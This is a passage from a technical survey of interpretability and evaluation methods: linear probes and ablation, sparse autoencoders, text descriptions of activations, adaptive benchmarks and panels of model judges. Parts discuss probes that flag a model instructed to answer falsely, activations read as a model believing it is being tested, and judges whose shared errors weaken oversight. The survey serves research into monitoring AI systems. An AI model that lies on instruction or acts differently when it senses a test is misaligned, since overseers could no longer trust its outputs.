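This is enough to raise an alarm, but it does not show that the model uses this direction to decide whether to misbehave. The researchers' explanation is that the two kinds of input produce such different activations that many directions would separate them.

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers often remove the probe's direction from the activations and let the model continue:

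h′ = h − ((h · w) / |w|²)w

To test whether a model needs a property, some researchers remove the direction a probe uses to read that property and then measure the model's performance. They take a large drop as evidence that the model needed the property, and no drop as evidence that it did not. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the property may survive the removal. Suppose two activations both record the same value y, and the probe reads the first. Removing the probe's direction changes (y, y) to (0, y), but a new probe can still read y from the second activation. The model's performance collapses if it reads the first activation and does not change if it reads the second.

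Jiang removed the directions that probes had found in networks trained on simple tasks. A small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested lost close to a third of its accuracy when Jiang removed the probe's direction, yet a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. In Mamba, a pretrained model that had to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, removing the direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. When Jiang kept removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance, Mamba lost almost all its accuracy.

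Jiang also removed the same number of random directions, to check that such damage did not come just from deleting a lot of activations. Removing the directions found by probes lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing random ones lowered it by less than 3%. This is much better evidence that the models use the information the probes found. But the test covers only information that a linear probe can read, so a property encoded like an exclusive-or could survive the removal.

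### A truth probe and the answers it predicts

A probe may read a direction that affects the model's behaviour and still mislead researchers about which parts of that direction matter. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. Their probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly at layer 20.

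They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activations as combinations of 16,384 learned features. They then ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would have produced about 2.

The researchers then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer changed. They also measured the relative change in the probe's reading.

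| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the reading | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features closest to the probe's direction moved its reading three times as much as those high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. The gap in answers changed was smaller when features were ranked on half the statements and tested on the other half. In that test, features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, while an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%.

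The paper's title suggests a sharper separation than the results support. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction itself affected behaviour. The first row of the table shows that the probe could also help find influential features once the researchers accounted for how active each feature was. The geometric ranking was the poor guide, because it can rank a feature highly even if the feature is hardly ever active.

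Tiwari and colleagues also report that removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, which they interpret as a consistent push towards "False". But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the removal, so the removal changed 12.1% of the "True" answers and 4.4% of the "False" ones, a much weaker contrast than 86 to 4. The model's accuracy also fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal did not make it more honest. These results come mainly from one model and one layer, and by Jiang's argument, removing one direction cannot show how much the model depends on information about truth.

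### Prompting and probing the same models

Prompting and probing can give very different impressions of the same model. Schumacher and colleagues compared them on six sets of time series, with tasks such as recognising what people are doing from their phones' motion sensors. The models received each series as digits and as a picture. The researchers either asked the model for the category or trained a linear probe on its activations from the same prompt. They scored both methods with F1, which penalises missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result.

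| Model | Prompting | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.150 | 0.611 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.649 |
| Qwen | 0.242 | 0.672 |
| Network with random weights | – | 0.583 |

When asked directly, all three models did slightly worse than random guessing. Prompt wording does not explain the difference, because the best and worst of ten versions of a prompt were only 0.088 apart on average. Adding two worked examples to the prompt did not help.

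Schumacher and colleagues conclude that prompting underestimates what the models represent. But the probe had a large advantage, since it learned from a full set of labelled examples while the prompted model had at most two. A probe on a network with random weights also scored 0.583, so a probe can classify many of these series even from an untrained network's activations. Probes on the trained models scored only 0.03 to 0.09 higher, far less than the gap of about 0.4 between prompting and probing.

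How much a model's training adds to a probe's score also depends on the form of the input. When the input was only digits, the probe on Llama scored 0.547, slightly below the 0.572 for the random network. When the input was only pictures, the probe on Llama scored 0.678, while the random network scored 0.172, the same as always guessing the most common category. These comparisons are rough because there was only one random network, but they suggest that training helped the probe a lot with pictures and little with digits.

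The prompting score matters to a user who plans to ask the model for the category, and the probe's score to a developer who has labelled data and access to the activations. The developer may do better with a specialised model, though, since the best one in the study averaged 0.791.

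## What sparse autoencoders and written descriptions of activations add of their own

To train a probe, a researcher has to choose a property and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from unlabeled activations, and people or language models then work out what each direction responds to. Some newer methods describe the activations in English. Both approaches can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but their readouts also depend on more choices than a probe's do.

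### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a code f, a list of numbers that is usually longer than x and consists mostly of zeros. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation of x:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Training determines the matrices E and D and the constants b and c. The function σ turns negative numbers into zeros. Each entry of the code belongs to one feature, which is active when its entry is above zero. Each feature also has a direction, which is one column of D, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its entry in the code and adds up the results.

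Training minimises

loss = |x − x̂|² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty that grows as more features become active or their values increase, and λ sets its weight. A common alternative, TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest feature values. Neither version rewards features for being understandable.

Suppose two of Cedar's activations are (4, 1) when it reads a short number and (4, −1) when it reads a long one. If b and c are zero and the dictionary has only one feature, the best direction is (1, 0), which a researcher might label "number". The autoencoder then gives both inputs the same code and reconstructs both as (4, 0). With two features, it can split "number" into "short number", with direction (4, 1), and "long number", with direction (4, −1), and reconstruct both inputs exactly.

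The sparsity setting matters too. Suppose a dictionary has separate features for "number", "short" and "long", and each active feature adds a penalty of λ. The table compares ways of encoding a short number, including one that uses a single combined feature from another dictionary.

| Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error | Loss if λ = 0.5 | Loss if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "number" | (4, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
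| "number" and "short" | (4, 1) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| "short number" | (4, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

With the three separate features, the code with the lowest loss at λ = 0.5 shows that the number is short, but the one at λ = 2 does not. The combined feature gives a lower loss at both settings, but the code then doesn't show that short and long numbers have anything in common.

### Larger dictionaries

Features split in real models too. A feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three in a larger dictionary, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. If larger dictionaries only split features more finely, researchers might hope to reach a final list of basic features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call the features in such a list canonical if the list is unique and complete and no feature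 in it can be divided further.

One study tested whether autoencoder dictionaries are complete by training eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. When features from larger dictionaries were added to smaller ones, some reduced the reconstruction error, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

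To test whether features can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It rewrote each direction as a combination of about four of its own 2,304 features. The direction for "Einstein", for example, became a combination of features including scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the features in a combination, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Leask and colleagues explain that sparsity favours combined features, as in the last row of the table above.

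The first experiment is good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The second shows that many features can be broken down, but not that the parts are more basic. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the researchers had to choose its size and sparsity too. "Words starting with a capital E" also looks more like a fact about spelling than a component of the idea of Einstein. The study covered two small models and leaves open whether canonical features exist. Its advice is to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

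### Different seeds and massive activations

Two autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same activations, can also learn different features if they start from different random seeds. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features recurred between runs on Llama 3 8B. It also cites a later qualification by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that different runs largely cover the same spaces even when the individual features differ. The runs may therefore divide much of the same information into different features.

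Delisle and Tan found that the features most important to a model were less likely to recur in another run than features chosen at random. They measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much worse the model became at predicting text. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

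They trace this to massive activations, a few extremely large values that affect the model's attention. These values can make most of the variation in a layer lie along a single direction (97% in GPT-2). A TopK autoencoder can reproduce that direction with one feature, or with several that point partly elsewhere and cancel each other's errors. The set of features differs from seed to seed. Removing one feature from a set of several leaves the others' errors uncancelled, which damages the model's predictions and makes the removed feature look important.

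The dominant direction also inflates the reconstruction score. If that direction accounts for 97% of the variation, an autoencoder that reproduces it exactly but misses 20% of the rest misses only 0.6% of the total and scores 99.4%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variation overall but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction.

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove this direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, between 4% and 39.5% of the top 50 features recurred without this remedy, and between 73% and 99.5% recurred with it. On GPT-2, adding a penalty on the size of the code's entries to the loss raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

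The problem affects only some autoencoders. In two Gemma models, 87% and 92% of the top features recurred without correction. In several widely used public dictionaries, the error outside the dominant direction was only 2% to 5% higher than the overall error. The ranking also depends on how researchers remove a feature. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's value with another of its usual nonzero values instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 features recurred in GPT-2 without the correction, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B. Across whole dictionaries, only 44% to 68% of features recurred even with the correction. Massive activations therefore explain much of the instability among the top-ranked features but little of it among ordinary ones.

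### Features in untrained networks

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by whether its features have clear descriptions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this standard on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights, then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from text that activated it, then used the description to predict whether marked words in other passages activated the feature.

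In many settings, especially with larger models, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance.

The descriptions of random networks may well be accurate. Even with random weights, a network responds to the same word in similar ways, so a feature can reliably detect "rugby". The description is then about the input, not anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of trained models, but not in random networks. The autoencoder features therefore differed between the networks in a way that the description scores did not show.

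An earlier version of the paper, cited in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), had the bolder title *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The later version criticises the scores but accepts that autoencoders can find learned features in trained models. It also cites contrary evidence from Bricken and colleagues, who found that description scores separated trained from random single-layer networks, and from Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

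### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested thousands of small volumes without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% significance level, 1,000 tests on noise give about 50 false positives.

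*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar problems. It uses "dead salmon" for cases where an analysis finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. In its demonstration, some activations of a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights correlated with whether sentences from film reviews were positive. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove these correlations, as it did for the salmon, but it would not remove Heap and colleagues' result, because the features they found in random networks do respond to particular words.

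The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with random ones, as well as with chance. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random networks, and gives each a score, such as a probe's accuracy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, none of which match the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

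This test, run with 100 random networks, weakened some familiar results. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they didn't significantly beat probes on the random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. In Pythia-160M, the network's representations of place names explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates before any layer had processed them. The trained layers did significantly better than random ones by the end of the network.

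A network that fails this test may still have learned something relevant. The random versions of BERT still receive the words of a review, and the words alone reveal a lot about its sentiment. The test measures what training adds beyond that. For sentiment, this addition grew in later layers but did not reach significance. For other questions, the paper suggests randomising only some layers, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained network.

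*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers it a more fundamental problem that incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. In its simplest example, two components, A and B, each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Disabling either one alone leaves every output correct. One researcher could therefore conclude that A produces the output and another that B does, and neither explanation is simpler. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which an explanation based on B alone does not predict. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation based on A alone.

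The paper turns this into a general measure of how well an explanation e fits:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

The questions can include what happens when someone changes a component. D measures the size of an error. If several explanations tie for the lowest L, the researcher should report all of them or ask questions that separate them. The paper also recommends reporting the remaining error, the variation in results between seeds and datasets, and the random or shuffled comparisons tried. By this standard, two autoencoders that reconstruct activations equally well with different features are competing explanations, and reconstruction error alone is not enough to choose between them.

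### Features that correlate and features that act

Researchers often find features through correlations and then edit them to change a model's behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why this can fail. If two activations always match, as in Jiang's example, editing the one the model does not read has no effect, however well it predicts the output. The paper also proves a result for a broad class of possible models. If an edit, on average, moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary on ordinary inputs, no statistic based only on those inputs can determine the size of the edit's effect, or even whether the output rises or falls.

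A researcher with access to the model can get the missing information from the gradient ∇F, the rate at which the output F changes with each activation. The predicted effect of an edit Δ is the average of Δ · ∇F over the inputs.

Guo and colleagues compared the gradient's prediction of an edit's effect with a linear probe's, using autoencoder features from four models on up to eleven tasks. For small edits, the gradient's prediction was almost exactly right and was typically only 3% to 5% as large as the probe's. When the researchers removed single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored so low partly because it used only the last token and often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. The gradient describes only small changes, and for edits five times as large as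 a feature's highest observed value, its predictions were poor for most features.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B was given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that one discovery method ranked first barely affected the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

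### Putting activations into words

A natural language autoencoder uses English text as its code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how it works and criticises what people infer from it.

The method uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations in the place where a word would enter the model, and writes four or five short phrases. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the original activations from those phrases. Training rewards the verbaliser when the estimate is close. For three Claude models, the reconstructions recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations at a single layer.

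This reward does not require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the developers first train both copies on activations paired with Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. They then penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from the summaries' style. But a summary describes the model's input, which may differ from what the model is doing with that input.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction proves only that the text identifies the activations. Suppose some activations rise whenever a prompt is laid out like a benchmark, and the verbaliser writes "the model believes it is being tested". The reconstructor can learn to raise those activations whenever it is given that phrase. The reconstruction would be just as good if the phrase were "the prompt looks like a benchmark", although only the first phrase attributes a belief to the model. Mahran's "Hello"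 dialogue has the same weakness.

The developers also had evidence besides reconstruction. In one case, the descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the developers to faulty training data with translated prompts but untranslated replies. The faulty data existed whether or not the descriptions were accurate, so the case is good evidence that the method can help researchers find real problems.

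In another case, Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit", according to a description of its activations. The developers changed the word in the description to "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This shows that the added difference conveys "mouse" to the model, but it might work like an instruction in a prompt, so the result is weaker evidence that the original activations contained a plan to write "rabbit".

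Claims about a model's beliefs need still more care. When the developers made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often. The same thing would happen if the activations tracked artificial wording, whether or not the model had any belief about being tested. A better check would include real users' requests written in the style of a benchmark. Anthropic recommends reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming findings by other methods.

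### What interventions can settle

If a feature were only an artefact of the autoencoder, editing it should not change the model's answer in the way its label predicts. Lindsey and colleagues ran such a test in 2025, and Šekrst and Geld treat it as the best available standard. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An arbitrary edit would be very unlikely to produce the capital that the label predicted.

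A large effect is less convincing if nobody predicted what it would be. Delisle and Tan's unstable features, most of which did not recur with another seed, also had large effects when removed. But removing them made the model worse at predicting text in general, which is different from changing one answer in a specific way. In a good test, researchers therefore state the expected answer in advance and compare the edit with others of similar size, much as Tiwari and colleagues compared their chosen features with random ones.

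A further complication in the Dallas experiment is that the features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute model trained to imitate Claude's computations using sparse features, rather than from Claude directly. The path from "Texas" to "Austin" is therefore a path through the substitute, which might produce the same outputs as Claude by a different route, as A and B do in the dead salmon paper's example.

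However, Claude itself produced the answer "Sacramento". If the substitute had seriously misrepresented Claude's computation, edits based on its features would often have failed. Šekrst and Geld accept this and conclude that the experiment reduces the problem of the substitute but does not remove it.

The experiment is good evidence that Claude's activations distinguish Texas from California, and that later steps use the distinction to choose a capital. It is much weaker evidence that Claude has a single unit for Texas, since several finer features from a larger dictionary might produce the same answer if researchers edited them together. Researchers could check this by repeating the edit with transcoders of other sizes and seeds. But the original analysis took a lot of human work for a single prompt, so researchers will probably test few features this thoroughly.

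## Whether a redesigned evaluator removes the limit

Evaluators who doubt a score can change the instrument, just as researchers who doubt a feature can look for it again with another dictionary or seed. Evaluators have four main ways to do this, each of which acts on a different limit.

| Remedy | What it can improve | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Better-placed questions | Precision about a model's ability | Differences the grader misses in the replies |
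| A sharper evaluator | The distinctions one grader draws | Distinctions that even this grader misses |
| Several different evaluators | The distinctions that at least one of them draws | Distinctions that all of them miss |
| Calibration on known cases | Knowledge of the instrument's noise and bias | Faults that none of the known cases exposes |

### Choosing questions during the test

A fixed benchmark puts the same questions to every model, so a strong model spends much of the test on questions it was almost certain to get right. Adaptive tests, which are common in human education, choose each question based on the answers so far. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) built one for language models. Using the published results of 102 models on six benchmarks, they fitted the two-parameter item response model to each benchmark, which gave every question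 a difficulty b and a discrimination a. To test a new model, their program estimates its ability θ, calculates the information a²p(1 − p) that each unused question would give at that θ, and asks the question with the highest value. It updates the estimate after each answer and stops after a set number of questions.

Suppose the current estimate is θ = 1 and two questions remain. The first has a = 1 and b = 1, so its information is 0.25. The second is more discriminating but much harder, with a = 2 and b = 3, and its information is only 0.07, so the program selects the first. If an earlier run of correct answers had put the estimate at 2, their information would be 0.20 and 0.42, and the program would select the second.

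Hofmann and colleagues tried this on versions of six models saved at different stages of training. To measure validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that targets the same ability, and recorded how many places the prediction was off. To measure variance, they divided the score's total up-and-down movement during training by its overall change, so a steady rise would give about 1.

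| Questions per benchmark | Selection and scoring | Error in predicted rank | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random, accuracy | 20.0 | 29.0 |
| 10 | Random, estimated ability | 14.1 | 18.2 |
| 10 | Adaptive, estimated ability | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| 100 | Random, accuracy | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| 100 | Random, estimated ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| 100 | Adaptive, estimated ability | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| 500 | Random, accuracy | 9.1 | 10.2 |
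| 500 | Random, estimated ability | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| 500 | Adaptive, estimated ability | 8.3 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in validity came from replacing accuracy with estimated ability. Adaptive selection did more to reduce variance, and at 500 questions it accounted for the entire reduction. Validity here means only agreement between similar benchmarks, so it would not reveal a fault they share.

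The program also avoided questions with wrong answer keys. A random set of 100 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. Strong models often "fail" mislabelled questions, so these questions have low discrimination and the program rarely picks them. This protection depends on the rest of the benchmark being sound. In the bAbI deduction task, a model's answers seemed to depend on which animals it tends to name, so a question with the same fault as the others could look highly discriminating.

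Adaptive selection can choose only from existing questions. Filling a gap in a benchmark's range of difficulty requires writing new ones, as BenchFill does. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions none of the 102 models solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model would soon reach those questions, and the program would have no basis for choosing among them until someone refitted it with newer results.

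A single ability estimate can also hide differences between models. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models' answers to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Two versions of Mistral 7B differed by 17 correct answers overall. On questions about humorous misspellings of names, one did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. An adaptive test that estimates one ability would give these models similar results, however well it chose the questions.

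### Harder questions and a weak grader

Better questions help much less if the grader can't tell good answers from bad ones. Let t be the chance that a grader accepts a correct answer, f the chance that it accepts a wrong one, and p the share of questions a model truly gets right. The model's expected score is

score = f + (t − f)p

If a grader accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the measured gap between two models' scores is t − f times the true gap. If t is 0.95 and f is 0.15, a true gap of 20 points becomes 16. If the grader accepts 90% of all answers, right or wrong, both models score 90%, even if harder questions widen the true gap to 30 points. If t − f is small but above zero, a very large number of questions can still reveal the difference. Harder questions may also make the grader worse, since errors in difficult work are often harder to spot.

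Mahran makes the same point about distinctions, that harder questions and richer scaffolding change what the examinee shows but not the evaluator's partition. However, a well-chosen question can let a coarse evaluator detect the examinee's weakness. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, so an answer-only judge misses the error. It would catch the same error in 16/62, where cancelling gives 1/2 and the correct answer is 8/31. The second question exposes the error without being much harder, but the developer could choose it only because she already suspected that method.

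### Adding a different evaluator

When no question makes a difference show up in the final answer, the evaluator has to read something besides the answer to detect it. The developer could replace the judge with one that reads both the reasoning and the answer, or add a second judge that reads only the reasoning. Mahran calls the combined partition of several evaluators their join, which separates two cases whenever at least one of the evaluators does.

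Under his join criterion, a new evaluator adds discrimination only if it separates a pair that no existing evaluator separates. The proof has two cases. If the new evaluator separates such a pair, the new join separates it and the old one did not, so the new join is strictly finer. Otherwise, the old and new joins separate exactly the same pairs and are therefore the same partition.

The twenty worked solutions from Mahran's example form 190 pairs. The answer-only judge separates 180 of them and misses the ten that share an answer but differ in reasoning.

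| Second judge | Pairs it separates alone | Pairs it adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads whether the answer is odd or even | 100 | 0 | 180 |
| Reads only whether the reasoning is valid | 100 | 10 | 190 |

Both candidate judges sort the solutions into only two groups, so each is far coarser than the answer-only judge. Only the candidate that reads the reasoning separates any solutions that the answer-only judge groups together, and the two judges combined separate all twenty.

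The developer can lose the benefit of separate judges by combining their verdicts into one score. Suppose one judge gives a point for a correct answer and another gives a point for valid reasoning. A solution with flawed reasoning but the right answer gets one point, and so does a solution with valid reasoning but a wrong final answer caused by a copying mistake. A reader who sees only the total can't tell them apart, so the developer should report the two scores separately.

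Even the sharper evaluation can't prove that an examinee lacks an ability. In the echo test, an examinee that reads the reasoning can hide this by replying with a valid solution every time. It then fails the ten flawed items, exactly like an examinee that never reads the reasoning.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using models from several companies doesn't guarantee different distinctions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. The older measure they build on is

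κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. The new measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

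Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher the judge tended to score it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

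Some of that correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. The control is imperfect, because they measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions but the judges marked written answers. They also did not show that similarity causes the higher scores. But shared mistakes would explain much of the effect, because a judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from another model. If that is the cause, giving the judge a reliable answer key should help more than replacing it with another model of the same kind.

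Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. These models are no longer current, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found strong overlap among more recent ones. There, Kohli (2026) had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with

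effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and ρ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Its majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two related datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 items in the first dataset, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong.

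The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to panels, since an evaluator without an answer key may not know which judge is best. The correct label was also the majority choice of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. However, the effective number of votes was also 2.0 on a task that involved choosing the better of two answers. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a standard model of their individual error patterns, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that independent voting would have added.

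Other panels are also worth fewer independent votes than they have judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten open judges are worth 3.51 independent ones, and that their shared errors have no simple explanation in model family, prompt style or training seed. In *RoPoLL* (2026), average correlations between 13 judges range from 0.49 to 0.71 across three datasets. The formula approaches 1/ρ as k grows, so even an unlimited number of judges with these correlations would be worth only about 1.4 to 2 independent votes.

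Effective votes measure how well averaging removes noise, and the join measures something separate. Five answer-only judges that misread digits independently would count as five effective votes, and their majority would rarely get a digit wrong, but they would still miss every flaw in the reasoning. A judge that reads the reasoning could expose those flaws even if it made many random mistakes, and averaging its repeated verdicts would then reduce those mistakes.

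### Calibration on known cases

Calibration tests an evaluator on cases whose correct result is already known, such as the sound and flawed anchors used to test a new judge. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) applies calibration to readings of a model's neurons, the individual units inside each layer. He argues that such a reading counts as a measurement only if it comes with a declared set of inputs, a unit, checks that the numbers reflect the model, and the smallest change it can resolve.

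To find out which neurons respond to a Python `for` loop, Wilam generates three sets of code. Set A contains loops. Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as inside a comment or a variable name. Set C is ordinary code. The names, lengths and surrounding statements follow their frequencies in a large public collection of Python. For each neuron, the profile is roughly

(average activation on A − average activation on B) / ordinary spread on C

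A neuron that averages 3 on loops and 1 on the other uses, with an ordinary spread of 0.5, gets a value of 4. One that averages 40 and 20 with a spread of 20 gets only 1, despite the larger raw difference.

Wilam then generates sets A and B again, with new surroundings, and uses the distance between the two profiles as a unit of noise. Before interpreting a profile, he runs nine checks. Two are compulsory and require the real profile to be larger than those he gets by shuffling the A and B labels or by comparing two halves of the same set. The other seven determine how a profile can be used. For example, if lengthening the code changes a profile, no one should use it to compare code of different lengths.

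Wilam tested the method on OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model trained on code. The compulsory checks ran on 31 elements of Python, and for each the real profile was at least six times the level that chance would rarely exceed. Profiles changed by more than the unit of noise almost everywhere, even between saved versions of the model only 1,000 training steps apart. The method can therefore date a change to within about 1,000 steps, the smallest gap between saved versions.

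The readings distinguished between two uses of `for`. Wilam took the 5% of neurons that responded most to `for` in a loop and the 5% that responded most to `for` in a list comprehension, a compact way to build a list. The two sets shared about a quarter of their neurons, compared with an expected 5% for random sets and 87% for two readings of the loop. A linear probe distinguished almost every element from its control set with close to 100% accuracy, so its accuracy, like scores on a saturated benchmark, could not be used to rank the elements.

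Wilam also switched off the selected neurons and measured the model's predictions where Python's grammar fixes the next token. This typically did 0.40 nats more damage than switching off random neurons, equivalent to cutting the probability of the right token by about a third. The damage exceeded the random average for 14 of 16 elements. This is good evidence that the profile finds neurons the model uses, although the effect varied widely.

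The checks also found that, for eight kinds of statement, including loops, the surrounding code in input sets A and B differed by more than Wilam's design allowed, so those profiles partly reflect the surrounding code. Changing the mix of surrounding code also moved the typical profile by 2.34 units of noise. Users could learn from calibration which comparisons to avoid, but it did not remove these problems. The method has so far covered one model and one programming language, and it measures only concepts researchers have named in advance.

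### Behavioural tests and internal readouts together

A behavioural test and an internal readout are more likely to complement each other than two judges reading the same text are. A probe may separate states that lead to identical answers, and a behavioural test can show whether the model acts on a distinction the probe found. For example, if a probe correctly reads which animal the wolves in a bAbI story fear, but the model always answers "mouse", the developer learns that the information is present but the model fails to use it.

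Agreement is strongest as evidence when the two methods would probably fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 20% chance of wrongly crediting a model that lacks an ability. Both will do so 4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 12% of the time if their errors correlate at 0.5. If a probe and a test both respond to question length, their agreement may show little more than that the questions differ in length. Agreement also provides no evidence about a distinction that both instruments miss.

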